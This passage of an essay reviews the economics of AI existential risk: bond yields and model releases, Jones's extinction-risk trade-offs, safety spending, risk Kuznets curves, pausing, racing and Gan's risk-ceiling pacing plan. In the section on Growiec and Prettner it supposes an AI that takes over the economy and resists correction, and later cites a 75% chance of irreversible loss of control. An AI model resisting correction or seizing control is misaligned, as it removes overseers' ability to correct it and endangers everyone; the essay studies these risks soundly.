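The evidence that people behave this way is stronger for expected growth than for expected extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth, though the data cover only a few decades. For extinction, Chow and colleagues rely mostly on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support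 the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but a positive test for Huntington's is much more convincing than an argument about AI.

The formula also covers only extinction. The prospect of a disaster that leaves survivors poor would give people a reason to save, which lowers interest rates. If people permanently lost control to AI but lived comfortably, their bonds might keep paying. A p(doom) that includes such outcomes could be high without raising interest rates.

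### What current yields rule out

The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields are a fairly direct measure of real interest rates. The 10-year yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022, when the 30-year yield was also 1.6%. In August 2026 the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at the highest real yield since October 2001, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The record for 30-year TIPS is 4.40%, from the first few years after the Treasury introduced them in 1998, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields Boring But Valuable* (2026).

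The formula predicts the level of real interest rates poorly. Taken literally, a 3% real rate fits normal growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, but the 30-year real rate averaged only 0.7% in 2022, which would imply that investors expected the economy to shrink for 30 years.

Changes in rates are probably more informative. The 30-year rate has risen by about 1.4 percentage points since 2022. If AI accounted for all of that rise, the chance of transformative AI within 20 years would be somewhat more than 20% in Chow and colleagues' model. In the same model, a 50% chance within five years would have raised the rate by 13 percentage points.

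AI expectations probably explain much less than the whole rise, though. TipsWatch attributes most of the 2026 increase to an inflation shock. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says the rise since the pandemic is probably due to monetary policy. He says companies borrowing to build data centres, as Meta did with a bond worth about $27 billion, are probably pushing rates up too. That borrowing raises rates now even if the data centres prove to be a waste of money. Government borrowing also pushes rates up because it competes for the same savings. The Congressional Budget Office expects US federal debt to rise from about 100% of GDP to 172% by 2055.

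Halperin thinks current interest rates rule out only a confident forecast of something like 30% growth in the near future. Growth of 5% would be exceptionally high by historical standards, but he says it would be hard to detect in rates.

A moderate p(doom) would be even harder to detect. If the hazard is constant, the formula implies the following increases:

| Chance of extinction | Added to the 10-year rate, if the chance is over 10 years | Added to the 30-year rate, if the chance is over 30 years |
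|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would add only about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year interest rate. The yield on ordinary 30-year Treasury bonds fell by slightly more than that between 5 October and 23 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Even Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is hard to rule out from interest rates, because the 10-year real rate has risen by 1.3 points since 2022. Current rates are strong evidence that investors don't expect an imminent growth explosion, but much weaker evidence that they consider AI safe.

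### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

Another way to isolate AI's effect is to look at bond yields around the times when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

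Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple formula predicts that yields rise if new models make investors expect faster growth. The fall began before the models were released, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad. They checked whether the median forecast for when general AI would arrive on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases and didn't change significantly around the other 13.

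Other news also moves bond prices, so they also measured how yields changed around random dates from the same years, repeating the draw 5,000 times. Within 15 trading days on each side, and after adjusting for the number of bonds tested, the fall in yields around all releases had a p-value of 0.039, meaning that random dates would rarely produce a fall that large. For the faster releases, the p-value was 0.007. With 30 days on each side, only the result for the faster releases remained statistically significant. The direction for those releases was the same in each year from 2023 to 2025.

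The pattern seems unlikely to be pure chance, but its estimated size is hard to trust. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many of the windows overlap, and Andrews and Farboodi had to estimate which release caused which change.

In the basic model, the fall in yields has two main explanations. With risk aversion of 2, the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here is one that makes bonds irrelevant, either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money. The formula multiplies growth by risk aversion, so the chance of an extreme outcome has to fall by twice as many points as growth to produce the same fall in yields.

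These effects look implausible when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the normal US growth rate. Alternatively, the annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points, so it must have been at least 2.9% beforehand. An annual chance of 2.9% compounds to 59% over 30 years, and hardly any investor seems to have believed in 2022 that the chance was that high. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the effects are surprisingly large and that the model makes unrealistic assumptions.

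Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether a change in extinction risk could explain the changes in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would be equally worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should affect both prices by the same percentage. But long-term ordinary bonds rose more, perhaps because investors also expected less inflation. The researchers conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that the data aren't enough to determine what investors expect it to do.

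### Could good news about AI lower interest rates?

Several economists think faster growth and lower interest rates could go together. This could happen, for example, if AI made the owners of AI companies vastly richer while most people's wages fell. Ordinary savers who saw this coming would want safe bonds to protect themselves, and their demand would push yields down.

A 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models this case. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Investors require shares to return over 20 percentage points a year more than bonds, up from 6.

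Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about ownership. They replied that investors influence prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so those who expect to become very rich should have the most influence, and they have little reason to save. They also doubted that 30% growth could happen without benefiting everyone. Maresca's model weakens the first reply, because in it the people who gain most from AI mainly hold risky assets, while more anxious people determine the price of safe bonds. The second reply is also doubtful, since growth reaches 18% in Korinek and Suh's simulations while wages collapse.

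Unequal gains from AI can lead to very high or very low interest rates, depending on how people obtain their share. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), people's share of AI's earnings depends on how much wealth they have when it arrives. They compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%.

Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. Yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download. This might be because investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but there have been few open releases, and the two kinds of model differ in other ways.

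Government finances offer another explanation. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. If productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year, US debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. Lenders might then accept a lower yield because repayment looks safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change around model releases in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

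Nicholas Decker raises a more basic objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). The formula assumes that money is worth less to people once they are rich, but AI might create things that nobody can buy today. If you expected a drug that adds 20 healthy years to your life to go on sale in 2040, you would probably save for it. People who live longer also need more savings. The Malawi study could therefore support the view that a good outcome would lower rates rather than raise them, since people who expected to live to 150, as Amodei hopes they will, might save more.

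These possibilities make moderate real rates weaker evidence against a coming boom than Chow and colleagues first suggested. Moderate rates are still fairly good evidence against a boom that most investors expect to share in soon.

### AI shares as insurance against AI

Share prices might help to show whether investors expect AI to cause a boom or a catastrophe. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts in its appendix that interest rates would be high in both cases. But if investors expected AI to be deadly, factories and other productive assets should become cheap, and things people can enjoy immediately should become expensive. If they expected a boom, companies that supply AI should become more valuable.

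AI shares are very expensive, and Chen shows that fear of AI could raise their prices, as optimism does. In his model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share of it, leaving them 25% poorer. AI companies' dividends rise sharply at the same time. An investor might therefore buy AI shares for the same reason people buy fire insurance, because they pay out when she most needs the money. If risk aversion is 4, as Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to a household after such a loss as before it.

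A small risk can then have a large effect on prices:

| Annual chance of the leap | Chance that it causes extinction | AI share price divided by dividend | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

People who fear losing their income to AI can buy AI shares as insurance, which raises the share price. Fear of extinction lowers it, because insurance is useless if nobody survives. High AI share prices could therefore reflect hope about AI, worry about jobs, or both, but they are poor evidence that investors expect extinction.

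The insurance is also incomplete, because much of AI's profit may go to founders, early investors and companies that don't exist yet, and ordinary households can't buy a share of that profit. If they could, most of the extra value of public AI shares in Chen's model would disappear.

Chen doesn't show that investors buy AI shares for protection. The comparison with real prices is loose, and expected profits alone could explain high prices. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to model releases in Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500. High share prices also aren't a simple forecast of growth, because a boom that raised interest rates would make future profits worth less today.

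### Can markets price extinction at all?

An investor who expects a boom can bet against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. Chow and colleagues calculate that a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds would lose about 60% of its value if real rates rose by three percentage points. By the same arithmetic, the rise of about 1.4 points since 2022 would have cost its holders around 28%, before counting interest. Chow and colleagues also mention that Christiano had written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds. Such a bet could have paid off even if AI did not contribute to the rise in rates.

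Betting on extinction is much harder, because the bet pays only if other investors become frightened and rates rise while everyone is still alive. If AI kills everyone suddenly, as Yudkowsky expects, an investor who bet on it earns nothing.

Chow and colleagues reply that someone who fears extinction can still benefit by borrowing now and enjoying the money or spending it on AI safety, even if market prices never reflect the danger. That is a good reason for her to save less, but it may not affect interest rates much. If the people who fear extinction hold only 1% of the world's wealth, everyone else can lend to them at roughly the usual rate. Traders' incentive to correct a mistaken forecast is strong for growth but much weaker for extinction.

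Many investors may also never have thought seriously about extinction. Chow and colleagues answer that markets can be very good at revealing information. After the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that lithium producers' shares had risen by 461%, and correctly inferred that the bombs contained lithium. The lithium case differs from AI extinction, however, because somebody already knew what was in the bombs and traders could soon sell their shares at a profit. Nobody knows whether AI will cause extinction, and if it did, investors would not be alive to sell.

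Investors do seem to respond to other fears about AI. In February 2026, an essay by Citrini described a future in which AI replaces office workers and spending collapses. It spread widely, and some observers blamed it for a fall in the stock market. Halperin takes the episode as evidence that markets look many years ahead, although he doesn't find the essay's economics convincing. Investors who fear a collapse in spending can sell shares in companies that depend on consumers and buy them back later for less, but no similar trade pays off after extinction.

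## How much risk growth is worth, and whether wealth lowers it

Economists have tried to calculate how large a risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. They have also asked whether growth changes that risk, since faster growth might get a society through a dangerous period sooner, and a richer society might spend more on safety.

### When to switch AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing human extinction in each year of use. Society decides how many years to run the AI. If people survive that long, they switch it off and keep the higher standard of living forever.

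To weigh growth against death, Jones needs a value for a year of life. He starts from the usual US figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years she might have left. That is about six times what an average American consumes in a year ($40,000). Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

annual chance of extinction × value of a year of life < growth rate

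with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At first the left side is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than 10%. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, they should stop.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion (σ in the interest-rate formula, γ in Jones's model), because it determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, however rich people already are. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. On Jones's numbers, wellbeing is then

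7 − 1/c

where c is consumption relative to today's and being dead counts as 0. Life today scores 6 and infinite wealth would score 7, so no amount of money can make life more than a sixth better. The best policies are very different:

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
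| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones calls the 1% hazard rate "completely made up". If it were 2%, the left side would start at 12% and society should never switch the AI on, for any of these values of γ. Doubling a rate that nobody has measured can therefore change the best policy from 40 years of AI to none, so the model is much more useful for showing what the best policy depends on than for choosing one.

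It also hides disagreement within society. With γ at 2 and a 1% hazard, Jones's formula implies that someone who consumes $80,000 a year should refuse the AI, because a year of her life is worth 13 years of consumption. Someone who consumes $20,000 should want to run it for about 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. No single policy suits both people, and both would bear the extinction risk of whichever policy was chosen.

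### When AI also lengthens life

Jones's second model is more realistic in two ways. The economy grows by 2% a year even without AI, and AI may also make people live longer. The risk is now a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI. These are the largest chances of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10% and longer lives | Infinite wealth at once | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
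|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

"Longer lives" means that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If γ is 2 or 3, this gain matters far more than money. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so a person with a 1% yearly chance of dying has 50 discounted years ahead of her. At 0.5%, she has about 67. She could accept a 25% chance of losing those 67 years and still expect 50, before counting any gain in wealth.

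Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade at over 10%. If his exact figure is close to 10%, it falls between these limits. With γ at 2, someone who accepted that figure should reject AI that only makes people rich, but might welcome AI that also doubles their lifespan. Amodei's hopes for medicine are therefore a stronger argument for taking risks than his hopes for growth.

But the gamble is less attractive if people could get the same medicine later and more safely. Jones says it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer reduce the risk. With his numbers, roughly an extra 0.5% of people die in each year of delay, because the death rate stays at 1% instead of falling to 0.5%. So, leaving lost consumption aside, a delay is worth it for people alive today if each year of it lowers the one-off risk by more than about half a percentage point.

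The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 10% of people die as equally bad. Many people would disagree, since extinction also prevents all future generations from existing. Jones tries giving the future more weight. With γ at 2, this lowers the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1% if people don't live longer, as one might expect, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they do.

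This happens because a lower death rate also means more people alive in every later century, and Jones's planner counts them all. It's hard to believe that someone who cares deeply about humanity's future should accept a 91% chance of ending it. The result depends on the assumption that humanity has only one chance to lengthen life, so there is good reason to question that assumption before taking the gamble.

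### Why Growiec and Prettner accept almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept from an AI takeover that raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. They set γ at 1.5 and discount the future by 3% a year. Their planner would accept a takeover only within these limits:

| What might go wrong | Limit |
|---|---|
| Extinction at the moment of takeover | A chance of up to 0.28% |
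| Certain extinction at a later date | No sooner than 196 years after takeover |
| Extinction after 50 years because the AI resists correction, plus a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction | A chance of up to 1.2% that the AI resists correction |
| A yearly risk that keeps rising as consumption grows | Never acceptable |

The 0.28% is surprisingly low. Jones's comparable limit is 4.9%, even though his γ of 2 is higher, which should make him more cautious. The main reason is that Growiec and Prettner assume life is already far better than death. They treat life at subsistence level as no better than death, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, while Jones uses six. For an average American, that is about $17 million per year of life. Under these assumptions, even infinite wealth would improve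 life by less than half a percent.

If a year of life were worth six years of consumption and everything else in Growiec and Prettner's calculation stayed the same, the limit for immediate extinction would be about 16%. With their original assumptions except for γ set at 1, it would be 45%. The 0.28% is therefore weak evidence about how much risk is acceptable. Growiec and Prettner warn that γ comes from studies of individual choices, and that nobody knows how well it describes humanity's attitude to extinction.

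Their account of delayed danger seems more useful. Suppose an AI runs the economy well for decades while producing a pollutant that nobody yet knows is harmful. If the AI resists correction, people may be unable to stop the pollution even after they discover the harm. People might also come to depend on machines that they can't operate or repair without the AI, and then the AI might stop working. In both cases the harm would become apparent only after decades of prosperity, so Jones's single gamble leaves out part of the risk.

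### How much to spend on safety

If companies are going to build AI anyway, the question is how much to spend on reducing its risks. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000).

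The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 1%, that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP, or about $13,000 per person, every year for the decade, which would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%.

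Other assumptions give quite different amounts:

| Change from the main case | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Society has 20 years to prepare | 10.2% |
| Society also counts one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. Optimal spending on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. In the main case it buys about $3 worth, but it would buy only about 30 cents' worth if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

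Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, and it would be hard to find enough useful work for trillions of dollars a year. But there is a case for spending far more than people do now even if the right figure is well below 15.8%. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Even if that has since risen a hundredfold, it is still under 0.02% of US GDP.

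Growiec and Prettner's own figures are much higher than Jones's. With γ at 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Growth of 30% would make up for that cut in about eight years, so the figure is less absurd than it sounds. But it assumes that this growth is certain and that spending can eliminate the risk.

Neither result relies on putting a high value on people who don't exist yet. Jones's main case counts only people alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They say a democratic government can't base policy on giving overwhelming weight to future generations, because that would require extreme sacrifices from people today.

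### Does faster growth shorten the danger?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how the speed of technological progress changes existential risk. They distinguish state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous technology such as nuclear weapons exists, from transition risk, which comes from making a new discovery, such as building an AI whose effects nobody can predict.

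Speed affects the two differently. Take a dangerous stage of technology that normally lasts 50 years and carries a 39% total chance of catastrophe:

| How the risk arises | At half speed | At normal speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed risk in each year | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| A fixed risk for each discovery | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| A risk for each discovery that doubles when progress is twice as fast | 22% | 39% | 63% |

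If each year spent at a dangerous stage of technology adds to the total risk, faster progress helps by getting society through that stage sooner. Stopping progress there would then be the worst choice, because a society that stayed at a 1% yearly risk would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. Faster progress can still raise the risk over the next few years by making dangerous inventions arrive earlier. Someone who cares mostly about the near future may therefore have more reason to favor slower progress than someone who cares about humanity's long-term survival.

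This argument holds only if a safer stage exists. If the yearly risk never falls far enough, catastrophe is eventually certain, and the speed of growth affects only when it happens.

For AI, the argument from state risk may be fairly weak. Growiec and Prettner cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction by 2100, of which AI contributes about ten percentage points. That leaves about seven points for everything else, or a little under 0.1% a year. Even if AI would end all those other dangers, delaying it by ten years would add less than one percentage point of risk, so the delay would reduce total risk if it made AI itself more than one point safer. The case for speed is much stronger if existing AI systems are dangerous and better ones would protect people from them.

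### When richer societies choose to be safer

Wealth could also lower the risk directly, as optimists about abundance hope. In Jones's model, richer people are less willing to gamble. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, society can give up some consumption each year to reduce the risk. While people are poor, they accept new dangers in order to consume more. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up more of it for safety. Under the best policy, the yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality.

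With faster growth, society then spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner reaches the wealth that pays for safety. Expecting a richer future also gives people a reason to protect it now. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

Much depends on whether policy keeps up with technology. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. The yearly risk is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows in line with the square root of 1 + t, the risk falls quickly enough to leave humanity a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows in line with 1 + t raised to the power of 1.5, that chance is zero. Most laws are probably closer to a fixed timetable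 than to the ideal policy, because a laboratory breakthrough doesn't make legislatures pass them faster.

Spending on safety also has to reduce risk. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a bigger economy greatly increases the danger and safety research soon stops producing much. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the early model made consumption the source of danger, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The newer version partly addresses this objection by linking risk directly to technology, but it still assumes that giving up consumption can make technology safer.

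Their argument is also about technology in general. The 2024 version describes an acceleration that applies equally to every sector. A government could accept the whole argument and still want to slow down AI while speeding up vaccines and AI safety research.

### The value of waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give a reason to adopt AI slowly. As Jones summarises it, if a technology has large benefits but also large, irreversible harms, it may be best to adopt it later, because waiting lets society learn about the harms first.

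For example, suppose a technology would bring benefits worth $100 billion but has a 10% chance of doing $500 billion of permanent damage. Adopting it now is worth $50 billion on average. If waiting a year costs $5 billion in benefits but reveals whether the technology is harmful, waiting is worth $85.5 billion on average, because people would adopt it only if it proved safe. There would be much less reason to wait if they could undo the damage cheaply, which is impossible in the extreme case of extinction.

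Waiting helps only if people use the time to learn something. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns this into a rule for how much a month's pause in AI development reduces total risk:

value of a month = learning × danger still ahead − danger of waiting

"Learning" is the fraction by which a month of safety research cuts all later danger, and the danger of waiting comes from the AI that already exists. In Gan's example, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at almost everything takes 18 months at full speed. Development at that speed carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project, which corresponds to a total danger of 1.386. At the start, learning is 0.086 and the danger of waiting is 0.002, so waiting a month is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By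 the 16th month the value is negative, because the existing AI is already very dangerous and little development remains.

Slowing AI development could raise the risk if safety research achieved nothing. Gan finds that, in that case, limiting the computing power for AI research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 would add 5.4 percentage points to the risk. This matches Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reasoning about state risk.

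### Rivals who don't share a planner

A single planner can choose caution without worrying that someone else will go faster, but companies and governments can't. For example, two companies might compete for a prize worth 10 to the winner, while the owners of each value their own survival at 100. Each company that races adds two percentage points to everyone's chance of dying. If both are careful, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 5. A company that races alone wins for certain but loses 2 from the added danger, which leaves it with 8. Both therefore race, and each ends up with 5 − 4 = 1.

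Greater wealth could end this race if it made survival more valuable. If the owners valued their lives at 300 and the prize was still worth 10, racing against a careful rival would be worth only 4, and both would choose to be careful. But if the prize also tripled, the race would continue. AI might well increase the prize as fast as it increases wealth, especially if the winner gains power over everyone else.

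A commenter in a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft made a similar objection, that fear of being conquered can drive a country to develop dangerous technology however much its citizens already consume. This is probably the most serious problem with relying on the Kuznets curve. Wealth could still help rival countries pay for inspections, but they would also have to agree on limits.

Growiec and Prettner note that the choice could fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies. If these leaders care much less about risk than the public does, or feel forced to compete, they could take a gamble for humanity that most people would refuse.

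Gan cites two 2026 papers, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh, that model rivals who respond to each other. A third, by Koh and Sanguanmoo, finds that a speed limit that adapts as people learn gives the best protection in the worst case. Gan simplifies the rivalry to a deadline, assuming that the leading developer can fall up to 12 months behind its full-speed schedule before a rival catches up.

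### Pacing AI under a risk ceiling

Gan asks whether a regulator could keep to that deadline and also limit the monthly risk to about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any protection, the final AI would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, which means the work takes at least 17 months. Developers have 30 months, including the extra year.

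In his plan, the developer uses the extra year first, doing only safety research on its existing AI. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. The total chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's main estimate. If safety research is less than 57% as productive, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

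Under this plan, customers would get no AI services for two and a half years and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. Few companies would stop selling voluntarily while a competitor continued. A less strict plan would reduce the five-year value by 4.1%, but it requires the regulator to be sure that safety research is at least as productive as the main estimate assumes.

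A monthly ceiling alone protects less than it seems to. Three companies that each ran a 1.6% risk every month for 30 months would together have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan's plan is much safer because the risk stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

As Gan says, the 8% depends on untested judgements. No one has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of losing control. The plan also assumes that lessons from early AI will still apply to much more capable AI. If half of that knowledge became useless, research would have to be more productive than the main estimate for the plan to work. Regulators would have to distinguish safety research from research that makes AI more capable, which is harder than counting chips. The model assumes that the rival doesn't react to the pause. If the rival sped up, the leading developer might have much less than a year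 to spend on safety.
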